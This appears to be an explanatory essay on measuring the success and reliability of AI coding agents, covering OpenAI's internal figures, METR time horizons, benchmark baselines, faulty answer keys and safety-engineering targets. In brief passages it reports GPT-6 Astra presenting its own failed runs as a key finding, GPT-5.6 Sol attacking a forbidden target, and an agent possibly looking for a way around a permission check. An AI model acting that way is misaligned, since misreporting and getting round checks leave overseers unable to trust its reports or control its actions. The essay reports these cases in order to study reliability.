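Anthropic's chat figures count a task as successful even if the user had to step in repeatedly. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (OpenAI, September 2026) reports how often OpenAI researchers' coding agents succeed without help. An AI agent judged whether each task in sessions from January to July had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person. It left out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

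Leaving out uncertain cases could bias the success rate in either direction. Suppose 37 of 100 tasks clearly succeeded, 43 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain. The published rate would be 37 out of 80, or 46%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Clear outcomes may also be more common in work that a program can check, where agents tend to do better.

In November OpenAI published a second report, *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier". EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed tasks without human intervention, which OpenAI made with an updated method.

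| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rates varied even more between types of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help in 79% of cases when monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% when writing code for inference and serving (running finished models for users). *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the 25% figure as a 75% failure rate, which is too harsh because some of those tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in. In the September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention, so the total success rate for tasks of that length was more than twice the unassisted rate.

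OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March may not come entirely from better agents. Success differs so much between types of work that a change in the mix alone can shift the overall rate. At the rates above, an agent would succeed 30% of the time if its tasks were 10% monitoring and 90% inference code, and 52% of the time if they were split evenly, without being any better at either. The September report describes a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring between January and August, which would raise the success rate. But it also says that researchers had begun to delegate longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower it. Grouping tasks by length only partly corrects for this second change, because a three-hour task in October may have been harder than one in March.

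An agent that fails more than half the time can still be worth using if its failures are quick to spot. If a researcher delegates a three-hour task with a 46% chance of success, the expected saving is 1 hour 23 minutes of work, before subtracting 15 minutes for checking the result. OpenAI's researchers evidently find this worthwhile. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier agents for three months. Researchers also complained about the agents' poor research judgement and about "AI slop". The saving shrinks if slop takes longer to check than the agent's better work.

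Anthropic estimates that the share of its own research work that Claude "led" grew from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. According to The Rundown AI, Claude leads a task if it does most of the work after a broad instruction, with a person supervising. This figure cannot be compared with OpenAI's 46% because it is a share of all work, not the share of attempts that succeeded.

### Naam's comparison with benchmarks

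OpenAI's agents in October were far more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but they completed fewer than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The technology writer Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that such data contradict the time horizons people extrapolate from benchmarks. He calculates an 80% horizon for each company from the figures in OpenAI's November report and comparable ones in Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

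For the benchmark side, Naam uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, to estimate a model's horizon on METR's test. He also compares the companies' figures with *AI 2027*, a forecast of rapid progress. The table shows how many times longer the 80% horizons are in each of these than in the companies' own work.

| Source of the longer horizon | Compared with OpenAI's work | Compared with Google's work |
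|---|---|---|
| ECI scores of matching models | 33 times | 41 times |
| Original *AI 2027* scenario | 111 times | 114 times |
| ECI estimate for the leading model on 1 September (26.7 hours) | 133 times | 177 times |

Dividing 26.7 hours by the ratios in the last row gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) is consistent with a short horizon. It finds no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, and describes some components as becoming automated while humans remain involved.

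OpenAI's two bands can be used to roughly check the 12-minute figure. If every task is placed at the geometric midpoint of its band (2.8 or 5.7 hours), a logistic curve of the kind METR uses can pass exactly through both success rates.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October figure of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. The calculation also shows why he finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon has grown much more slowly than in the forecasts. The odds of success improved more on longer tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve, so the 50% horizon more than doubled between March and October while the 80% horizon hardly moved.

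However, neither 80% horizon is well measured, because both are far shorter than the shortest task in the two bands. If the October success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks had been 30% instead of 35%, the same calculation would give an 80% horizon of 36 minutes, so a worse result on long tasks would more than double the estimated horizon. Measuring success directly on tasks of 10 to 30 minutes would provide much better evidence than any curve.

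### How much of the gap is real?

Naam's essay has an addendum on three objections: that ECI might not be the ideal measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks in real work might be impossible.

The ECI objection has some merit, because the longer horizons in the comparison were converted from an index rather than measured. METR's own horizons are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated them to allow for errors in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If the benchmark horizons were too long by that factor, Naam's ratio of 33 would fall to 14. But counting failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47% and would widen the gap.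 If Moss's disputed claim that METR overstates 80% horizons roughly tenfold is right, the ratio would fall to about three.

A lead by Anthropic could explain only part of the gap. The ratios of 133 and 177 compare the best model from any company with work at OpenAI and Google, so a better model at another company would inflate them. The ratios of 33 and 41 avoid this problem because they use the scores of matching models. They are about a quarter as large, so a lead could account for a factor of about four. Agents could still do much better on real work at Anthropic than at its rivals. Data as detailed as OpenAI's would settle the question, and Naam criticises Anthropic for not publishing it.

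Impossible tasks are a more serious problem for an 80% horizon. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a result that was a fluke, or to fix a fault in a system it has no permission to change. If 20% of delegated tasks of every length were like this, even a perfect agent could succeed on at most 80% of them. METR's tasks are meant to be possible. Broken tasks cause the same problem for a 99% horizon, but impossible tasks are probably much more common in real work.

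Dividing OpenAI's success rates by the share of tasks that were possible gives an estimate of how impossible tasks affect its figures, assuming that share was the same in both bands. If a tenth of the tasks were impossible, the October 80% horizon would rise from 16 minutes to 26. If a fifth were impossible, it would rise to 44 minutes, and if two-fifths were, to about 2 hours 25 minutes. The benchmark horizon for matching models is between 6 and 7 hours, if Naam used the same internal horizons throughout his comparison. Impossible tasks could therefore explain much of the gap, but they could explain all of it only if an implausibly large share of tasks were impossible.

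METR's and OpenAI's task times may also assume different levels of experience. The people METR timed were new to each task, so their times include learning how the code worked. OpenAI's estimates may be closer to the time an experienced colleague would need, although OpenAI did not specify the level of experience in its September report. If a newcomer takes three times as long as a colleague, a 16-minute task at OpenAI would be a 48-minute task on METR's scale, and Naam's ratio would fall from 33 to 11.

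Together these corrections could reduce the ratio from 33 to about 4, if newcomers have a threefold disadvantage and a fifth of tasks are impossible. But this assumes that every error inflates the ratio, and some errors could shrink it. If OpenAI's classifier is too generous, the true success rates would be lower and the real horizon even shorter. The agent's success rate on all of researchers' work would also be lower if they mostly delegate tasks that they expect it to manage.

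Epoch AI argued in an earlier article that horizons can vary by orders of magnitude between types of task, so a large difference would not mean that METR had measured its own tasks wrongly. Benchmarks favour tasks that a program can check, and Naam attributes much of the gap to this. Real work depends more on judgements such as which result to trust or whether a change fits the rest of a system.

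METR has started to test this kind of work by adding longer and more open-ended tasks to its measurements (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also graded philosophical arguments less well than people did, but they continued to improve quickly on tasks that software can check.

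## What should an agent's score be compared with?

In October, OpenAI's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. The researchers who delegated those tasks might have failed at some of them too, so the figure alone does not show whether the agents are more or less reliable than the researchers. To interpret a score, testers need a baseline, a fixed point of comparison such as a person, a trivial program or an older agent given the same tasks.

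### People timed on the same tasks

METR takes its human times from contractors who work professionally in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. They average about five years of relevant experience, and most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as quickly as they can. Nguyen and Fithian report that a task typically has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times and used an expert's value instead.

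Four attempts give only a rough estimate of a task's length. If people's times typically differ from the geometric mean by a factor of two, an average of four successful times will typically be off by a factor of 1.4, and an average of two by 1.6. Long tasks have even less data. For *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 version of the test, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

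Averaging only the times of successful attempts makes tasks look shorter than they are. Suppose two of four people finish a task in one and two hours, and the other two give up but would have needed eight hours each. The geometric mean of the two successful times is 1.4 hours, while the geometric mean of all four times would be 3.4 hours. The contractors are also new to each task, which makes tasks look longer, but there is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel.

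It also means that a task's human time does not imply that people always succeed at the task. In METR's data, contractors succeeded about half the time on 90-minute tasks, so their 50% horizon was about 90 minutes by the measure METR applies to agents. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore not obviously less reliable than a contractor who is new to the task.

Very little is known about how consistent people are. Testers can run an agent on the same task five times because it starts afresh each time, but a person would remember the solution. Comparing attempts by different people is an imperfect substitute. If half of all engineers always succeed at a task and half always fail, each engineer is perfectly consistent, yet two engineers picked at random have the same outcome only half the time. Agreement between people is therefore a lower limit on a typical person's consistency. Companies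 could measure consistency more directly by counting an analyst's errors in routine work, such as the sales manager's ten reports every Monday. Without such figures, no one can tell whether an outcome consistency of 0.60 is worse than a person's.

### The standard for an employee

A company that wants to delegate work may care more about its own standards than about a contractor's speed. Epoch AI gives models tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. The October round tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the criteria on average.

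*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) counts a score of 65% as a failure because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those tasks if an employee had submitted it. The missing 35% may also be the hardest part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing, an error that a reviewer would need to understand the experiment to notice.

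Hong (2026) describes the November round in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Again, no model met the standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. However, two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre, so whether an agent matches "human performance" can depend on which humans the testers choose.

The test is too small to rule out success on other work. If the 11 tasks in October had been a random sample of Epoch's work, zero successes would still be compatible with agents meeting the standard on up to 24% of it. The sample was not random, because Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could already do. Removing solved tasks also hides progress. If 11 tasks average 65% and a twelfth scores 100%, leaving out the twelfth lowers the average from 68% to 65%. Hong and colleagues write that Fable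 5.1 makes an acceptable chart in one try "most of the time". That is enough to justify dropping the task from a test of capability, but it doesn't measure how reliably Fable 5.1 can do it.

Another human baseline is finished, paid work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results for the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether the agent's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Fable 5 met this standard on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the test came out. A human professional would probably score well below 100%. If a second professional of equal skill did the same projects, evaluators would prefer the first one's work about half the time, apart from ties. Testers could measure the human score by commissioning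 two professionals for some of the projects.

### Agents that do nothing, guess or work from memory

A trivial baseline shows how much of a score requires no ability. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the airline part of τ-bench with an agent that returned empty responses. It succeeded on 38% of the tasks, compared with 35% for an agent based on GPT-4o. Some customers in the test ask for things the airline does not allow, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome in these cases is an unchanged database, so an agent that does nothing passes.

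The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) ran 14 models on the same 50 tasks in a single scaffold. At least seven, including GPT-5 at 30%, scored below the 38% that an agent gets by doing nothing. They were still no less useful than the do-nothing agent, which can never change a flight for anyone. The total score also doesn't show how well an agent does on the 31 tasks that the do-nothing agent fails. Claude Opus 4 passed 22 of the 50 tasks (44%). Depending on how many of those were among the 19 that the do-nothing agent passes, it succeeded on anywhere from three (10%) to 22 (71%) of the other 31. Testers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the two groups of tasks separately and by requiring the agent to tell the customer why it refused.

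The do-nothing agent would score even higher on reliability. It behaves identically on every run, and neither reworded prompts nor broken tools affect it, so its consistency and robustness are both 1 by the formulas of Rabanser and colleagues. If it always stated 38% confidence, its Brier score would be 0.76 and its overall reliability 0.92. A reliability score should therefore be reported with a success rate on tasks that require action.

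Random guessing sets the floor for multiple-choice questions. If an agent knows some answers and guesses the rest, and a guess is right with probability g, then:

share known = (score − g) / (1 − g)

Random guessing among five options scores 20% on average, so a score of 60% implies that the agent knew half the answers and guessed the rest. For a research agent, however, chance is too low a baseline. The news chatbots that Suzgun and colleagues tested did far better than chance even with search switched off. To measure how much searching helps, testers need to compare the agent's score with that of the same model without tools.

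### An old agent on the new test

Tests and scaffolds change over time. If an agent scored 60% on last year's version of a test and a newer agent scores 70% on this year's, the gain might come from the agent or from easier tasks. Testers can separate the two by rerunning the old agent on this year's version. If it scores 66%, the change in the test accounts for six of the ten points and the new agent for four.

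METR did this in January 2026, when it expanded its test from 170 tasks to 228, revised 53 of the existing tasks and moved to different testing software. The table shows how the estimated 50% horizons changed for two models.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes |
| GPT-5's horizon as a multiple of GPT-4's | 16 | 59 |

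Neither model had changed. Comparing GPT-4's old result with GPT-5's new one would have given a multiple of 25, which is wrong for both tests. The estimates have wide intervals, but METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. It also ran five models on the old tasks with both sets of software. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with the old software, but the software explained only a small part of the change in horizons.

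Testers can lose access to a reference agent. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models in its original data, partly because companies had withdrawn some of them. Re-running GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required substantial changes to the scaffold, which would have made them different agents. A model with downloadable weights is a safer choice because testers can keep a copy. It also has to be capable enough to complete some of the tasks, because if it fails them all, testers can't use it to tell whether the tasks have become harder.

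Even published scores for an old model can change. Fortune found that in OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, a score for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 83% to 80.5% and back to 83%.

Freezing the scaffold also keeps testers from mistaking a better scaffold for a better model. On the Remote Labor Index, the Center for AI Safety paired the newer models with stronger scaffolding, so the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% combines both improvements. A scaffold can affect scores greatly, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But a frozen scaffold can hold back a new model that was designed to work differently. Testers who can afford it should run the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds to see how much each change contributes.

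### Putting different tests on one scale

Often no agent has taken every test. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests, can still compare agents through the tests they share. It estimates an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each task from the same set of results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × (a − d)

Here p is the chance of success, a is the agent's ability, d is the task's difficulty, and β sets how steeply success falls with difficulty. An agent whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. METR's horizon curve has the same form, with the logarithm of the time a human takes on the task in place of difficulty.

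Suppose agent X has taken only test 1 and agent Y only test 2, and both scored 50%. A third agent took both and scored 73% on test 1 and 27% on test 2. If β is 1 and the tasks within each test are equally hard, the third agent's ability is 1 unit above the difficulty of test 1 and 1 unit below that of test 2. Test 2 is therefore 2 units harder than test 1, and Y is 2 units more able than X. Y should score about 88% on test 1. With 100 tasks in each test, the 95% interval for that prediction is about 78% to 94%. More agents that had taken both tests would narrow it.

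The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to whole benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. The formula determines only the differences between ability and difficulty, so adding 100 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, and the scale has to be set separately. METR sets its scale using human time, which Nguyen and Fithian compare to the way the Lexile Framework ties reading ability to an outside measure. Epoch does not tie its index to an outside measure, which lets it combine many benchmarks but makes the numbers harder to interpret. Gemini 4 Argon scores 166, and Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The index alone is not enough to tell how many fewer failures those eight points mean for a user.

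Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no available scale of AI capability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. A small gain on a benchmark could reflect a large gain in ability, or the reverse. Lewis accepts that a higher score is evidence of a better model, so we can still rank models by score, but we can't make statements such as "twice the improvement of last year". The objection is weaker for METR's scale, whose units have a meaning outside the test. But the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes supports Lewis, because it means that METR's units are unequal too.

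A single ability score also hides differences between kinds of work. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top Epoch's index, yet they were 17 points apart on Epoch's own tasks. An ability score doesn't measure consistency either. The hypothetical agents A and B both average 80%, but only B gets the same result every time it repeats a task. If the analysis gives all agents the same slope, it will treat A and B as equally able and miss the difference in reliability.

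### Faulty answer keys

Every agent in a comparison may face the same broken tasks. Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers in the key and ambiguous instructions. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' success rates were considerably higher on the 26 sound tasks than on all 50. Most agents' predictability was also higher on the sound tasks, especially their calibration.

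An answer key that rejects correct work makes a well-calibrated agent look overconfident. Suppose an agent gets 90% of tasks right and says it is 90% confident, but the key rejects correct work on a fifth of the tasks. If the agent passes none of those tasks, its measured success rate is 72% and its calibration score is 0.82 instead of 1. A company might then spend money correcting overconfidence the agent doesn't have.

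Consistency and robustness did not improve reliably on the sound tasks. Faulty answer keys can inflate outcome consistency by making an agent fail every time, as the missing Excel software did on GAIA.

The tests in SWE-bench Verified have both accepted incorrect solutions and rejected correct ones. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents passed with incorrect repairs on 5.2% of tasks because the tests missed important cases. The same line of work found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were incorrect. According to Epoch AI's page on *SWE-bench Verified*, OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions, and models had seen some of the problems in training. If the two kinds of grading error happen to balance, the average success rate may be about right even though many individual grades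 are wrong. Any measure of consistency or confidence based on those grades would then be unreliable.

Such flaws are common. Zhu and colleagues examined ten agent benchmarks and found that seven had tasks an agent could pass without the intended ability, or fail despite having it, and seven had grading that did not show whether the agent had succeeded. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing any task. Stewart (2026) announced in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI had also begun auditing benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart list eight reviews, in which one benchmark passed, three were flawed, and four could not be judged because too little information about them was published.

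### Contamination and saturation

Contamination means that a model has seen a test's questions or answers during training. Unlike an agent that finds the answer key with a search tool, a contaminated model needs no tools to get the answers, so a log of its actions may look normal. Memorised tasks distort consistency more than the success rate. If an agent has a 60% chance of passing each task, then memorising a fifth of the tasks, so that it always passes those, raises its success rate from 60% to 68% and its outcome consistency from 0.04 to 0.23.

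An older model that finished training before the test was published cannot have memorised it, which is another reason to keep one as a reference. Testers can also write new tasks, but this makes scores harder to compare with earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing a test's environment when the test is released, while Rabanser and colleagues want tests that generate fresh variations. Software that produces new tasks from fixed templates can partly meet both recommendations, for instance by changing the names, dates and amounts in a customer's request. Testers can then run a reference agent on both sets to check that the new tasks are as hard as the old ones.

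A test is saturated when the best systems score so high that it no longer separates them. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes METR's test as nearly saturated. The test's estimate of the 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours because few tasks were long enough for the model to fail. METR now labels estimates above 16 hours from those tasks as unreliable.

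Saturation is a particular problem for reliability because the differences that matter to users are often between very high success rates. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between failure rates of 50% and 25%, testers need about 55 independent runs per agent. For failure rates of 2% and 1%, they need about 2,300, although the failure rate is also halved. Testers who drop a task once agents mostly succeed at it therefore can't use it to measure differences between high success rates. A saturated test can still measure reliability if its answer key is nearly perfect, but a 1% error rate in the key would be as large as the difference between failure rates of 2% and 1%.

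### Targets from safety engineering

An agent can beat every other agent and still be too unreliable for dangerous work. Safety engineers therefore set absolute targets. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours, and SIL 4, the strictest level in an international standard for safety systems, as requiring a probability of dangerous failure below 1 in 100,000. The standard is somewhat looser for safety functions that are rarely needed, where SIL 4 covers failure probabilities from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 each time the function is called on.

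Neither figure is an overall success rate. The aviation target covers only catastrophic errors, and aviation has separate, looser targets for milder ones. A company could also set stricter targets for more serious errors, using its own numbers. The sales manager might tolerate a wrong monthly total in 1 of every 100 reports, but a deleted database in no more than 1 of every 100,000 runs.

Testing alone can hardly establish that an agent meets the strictest targets. By the 3/n rule, showing a failure rate below 1 in 100,000 runs takes about 300,000 runs without a failure. Showing a rate below one failure per billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure, or more than 340,000 years. A million copies of an agent could accumulate those hours in about four months, but copies of the same agent can fail together, and the developer might well update the model before the test ended.

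Aircraft makers calculate a design's risk from the failure rates of its parts rather than flying it for three billion hours. If two independent parts each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. But if one failure in ten disables both parts, both will fail about once in a million hours. Shared failures also limit the value of a second agent as a backup if both agents use the same model.

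The calculation works better when the backup is ordinary software. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden deletion in fewer than one run in 1,000, and a permission check stops at least 99 attempts in 100. Deletions then happen in fewer than one run in 100,000. Testers could support the first figure with about 3,000 runs in which the agent never attempts the deletion, and the second with about 300 simulated attempts that the check blocks. Testing the whole system directly would take about 300,000 runs. This calculation assumes that the agent does not look for a way around the check, which may not hold, since GPT-5.6 Sol attacked a forbidden target. A permission check also cannot recognise a wrong sales total, so for such errors the reliability target has to apply to the agent and its reviewer together.

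## Have newer models become more reliable?

METR's time horizons have grown exponentially, at 80% success as well as at 50%. Rabanser and colleagues tested models released over 24 months and found that accuracy had risen quickly but overall reliability had risen only a little. These findings can both be right, because time horizons grow as agents become able to do harder tasks, and an agent can succeed at more tasks without its repeated runs agreeing more often.

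### How fast horizons have grown

The doubling time of the 50% horizon depends on the period measured. METR originally estimated that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. It noted that growth might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every three to five months, but *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary, points out that this estimate relied on only six data points. The revised test of January 2026, which has twice as many tasks of eight hours or longer, strengthened the case for faster growth. Since 2023 horizons have doubled about every four months, and *METR Time Horizons* puts the latest growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. Over two years, a horizon grows 11-fold if it doubles every seven months and about 100-fold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

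METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It also sees no sign of growth levelling off. Nguyen and Fithian note that the horizons are estimated without using release dates, so the estimation method did not create the exponential shape.

They found that difficulty barely rises as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes, so horizons could grow a lot in that range without much improvement in the models. They also estimated each model's ability directly, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates almost matched METR's horizons. The chart therefore works as a record of ability on METR's tasks, even where a particular horizon in minutes is misleading.

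The doubling time is also more certain than any single horizon. When ErnestScribbler recalculated the horizons to allow for errors in the human times, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can affect it.

ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR timed stronger people on the harder tasks, which would make horizons appear to grow more slowly than they did. Suppose horizons appear to grow from 15 minutes to 16 hours in two years, which is six doublings, or one every four months. If the people who did the 16-hour tasks worked twice as fast as those who did the 15-minute ones, the longer tasks should count as 32 hours. Horizons would then have doubled seven times, or about every 3.4 months.

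Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a similar speed-up in several measures of capability, around the time the first reasoning models came out in 2024. Developers train these models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training reinforces the behaviour that scores well. This is easiest when a program can score the attempts, as in coding and mathematics. Epoch AI warns that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up as much.

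### METR's November 2026 update

By spring 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure the most capable models. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing tasks.

Kinniment and colleagues published an update on 20 November with tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish still doubles roughly every 3.6 months. *METR Time Horizons* had predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of spending on computing, but it had not slowed by November.

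Growth also outpaced a forecast from inside the field. In January, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours for the leading 50% horizon at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Less than two months later, after Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. If a working week means 40 hours, models reached the top of her range before the end of the year.

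The week is a rough figure because the human times for long tasks are often estimates. The longest of the old tasks also took only about 30 hours, and difficulty may rise at a different rate beyond that, so going from 20 hours to 40 may be a bigger or smaller step than going from two to four. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 already included 40 hours, so the growth is much clearer in the whole series than in a comparison of two models.

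The exponential growth was found on work that software can check, mostly software tasks, and progress is harder to judge on other work. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, Newsroom America reports. Yet METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, which suggests that an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful. Two verbal ratings a year apart are evidence of improvement but cannot give a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on such tasks will remain hard to establish.

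### Reliability scores over 24 months

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, where agents follow an airline's procedures, and hardly at all on GAIA, where they search the open web. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic scored similarly, so Rabanser and colleagues describe an industry-wide plateau rather than a weakness of one developer.

Princeton University added four models to its tracker in 2026: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. According to the tracker, all four were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but reliability did not improve at nearly the same rate. It improved slightly on τ-bench. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

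The overall score combines different trends. Calibration has improved noticeably, while discrimination changed differently on the two tests and sometimes got worse. Robustness had little room to improve, except when requests were reworded. The newest models break far fewer rules, but consistency has improved little.

The tracker's leaderboard, which combines the two tests, gives a rough idea of which measures rise with accuracy. The table compares the averages of the five least accurate agents with those of the five most accurate. The last column gives the difference between the two groups as a share of the distance from the less accurate group's average to a perfect score, so a rise from 0.60 to 0.80 would count as 50%.

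| Measure | Five least accurate | Five most accurate | Share of shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33% | 77% | 66% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 | 44% |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 | 20% |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 | 53% |
| Predictability (Brier score) | 0.57 | 0.81 | 57% |
| Calibration | 0.54 | 0.86 | 69% |
| Discrimination | 0.60 | 0.67 | 18% |
| Compliance with rules | 0.85 | 0.97 | 79% |

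This comparison is by accuracy, not by date, but it suggests that accuracy rises more than reliability partly because it starts lower. A success rate that starts at 33% can rise by 67 points, while a reliability score that starts at 0.73 can rise by only 0.27. Measured by the share of the shortfall removed, robustness, calibration and compliance are close to accuracy or ahead of it, and only consistency and discrimination are far behind.

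Some of the gains, however, may only reflect higher accuracy. About 70% of the difference in overall reliability between the two groups comes from the Brier score, which depends on accuracy. For example, if an agent always said it was 90% confident and its success rate rose from 33% to 77%, its calibration would rise from 0.43 to 0.87 and its Brier score from 0.45 to 0.80. Its discrimination would stay at 0.5, because its confidence would still not help predict which tasks it fails.

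Princeton University's team sees the improvement in calibration and safety as evidence that developers' deliberate work pays off, and suspects that developers do not yet aim for consistency or discrimination. Deliberate work may explain the improvement in safety, but the example shows that calibration could have improved without it.

### How both findings can hold

An agent's time horizon can grow quickly while its consistency does not. For example, suppose an agent's 50% horizon quadruples from one hour to four, and its logistic curve keeps METR's average slope of 0.6 per doubling. Its 80% horizon then also quadruples, from 12 minutes to 48. Suppose testers run the old and new versions many times on three tasks.

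| Task | Success rate, old | Success rate, new | Outcome consistency, old | Outcome consistency, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (4 minutes) | 92% | 97% | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Middling (2 hours) | 35% | 65% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Hard (16 hours) | 8% | 23% | 0.69 | 0.29 |
| Average | 45% | 62% | 0.49 | 0.42 |

On the easy task, the agent fails less than half as often as before, so its runs agree more. On the middling task, it used to fail about two runs in three and now succeeds in about two in three, so its success rate has nearly doubled but its runs agree exactly as often as before. On the hard task, the old version was consistent because it nearly always failed, and the new version is less consistent because it sometimes succeeds. The agent's average consistency across the three tasks has fallen, even though it succeeds more often on each of them.

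As agents improve, their consistency would rise on a test of easy tasks and fall on a test of hard ones. On a fixed test, consistency should therefore fall as weak agents improve and rise again once they succeed at most of the tasks. The 15 agents on the leaderboard fit this pattern. Average outcome consistency is 0.71 for the five least accurate, 0.67 for the middle five and 0.81 for the five most accurate, although these groups are small.

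METR's data contain the same kind of inconsistency. Cotra reports that of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time but only four reliably. Its results therefore varied on about half the tasks, compared with 17% of all the sets of repeated runs that Nguyen and Fithian analysed. Mixed results are more common near an agent's horizon, so as horizons grow, the inconsistency moves to longer tasks rather than disappearing.

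The example assumes that all tasks of the same length are equally hard for the agent. An agent like agent B, which always solves some tasks and never solves the rest, could go from solving 35% of two-hour tasks to solving 65%. Its horizons would be the same as those in the table, but its outcome consistency would stay at 1. A horizon alone therefore cannot show how consistent an agent is, or whether its consistency has changed.

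Newer models are more reliable for someone who keeps giving agents the same checkable job, in the ordinary sense that they fail less often. In the example, quadrupling the horizon multiplies the odds of success by 3.3 at every task length. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it quadruples in about seven. If the sales manager's monthly totals were a job of this kind and came out wrong 8% of the time in January, they would be wrong about 3% of the time in August.

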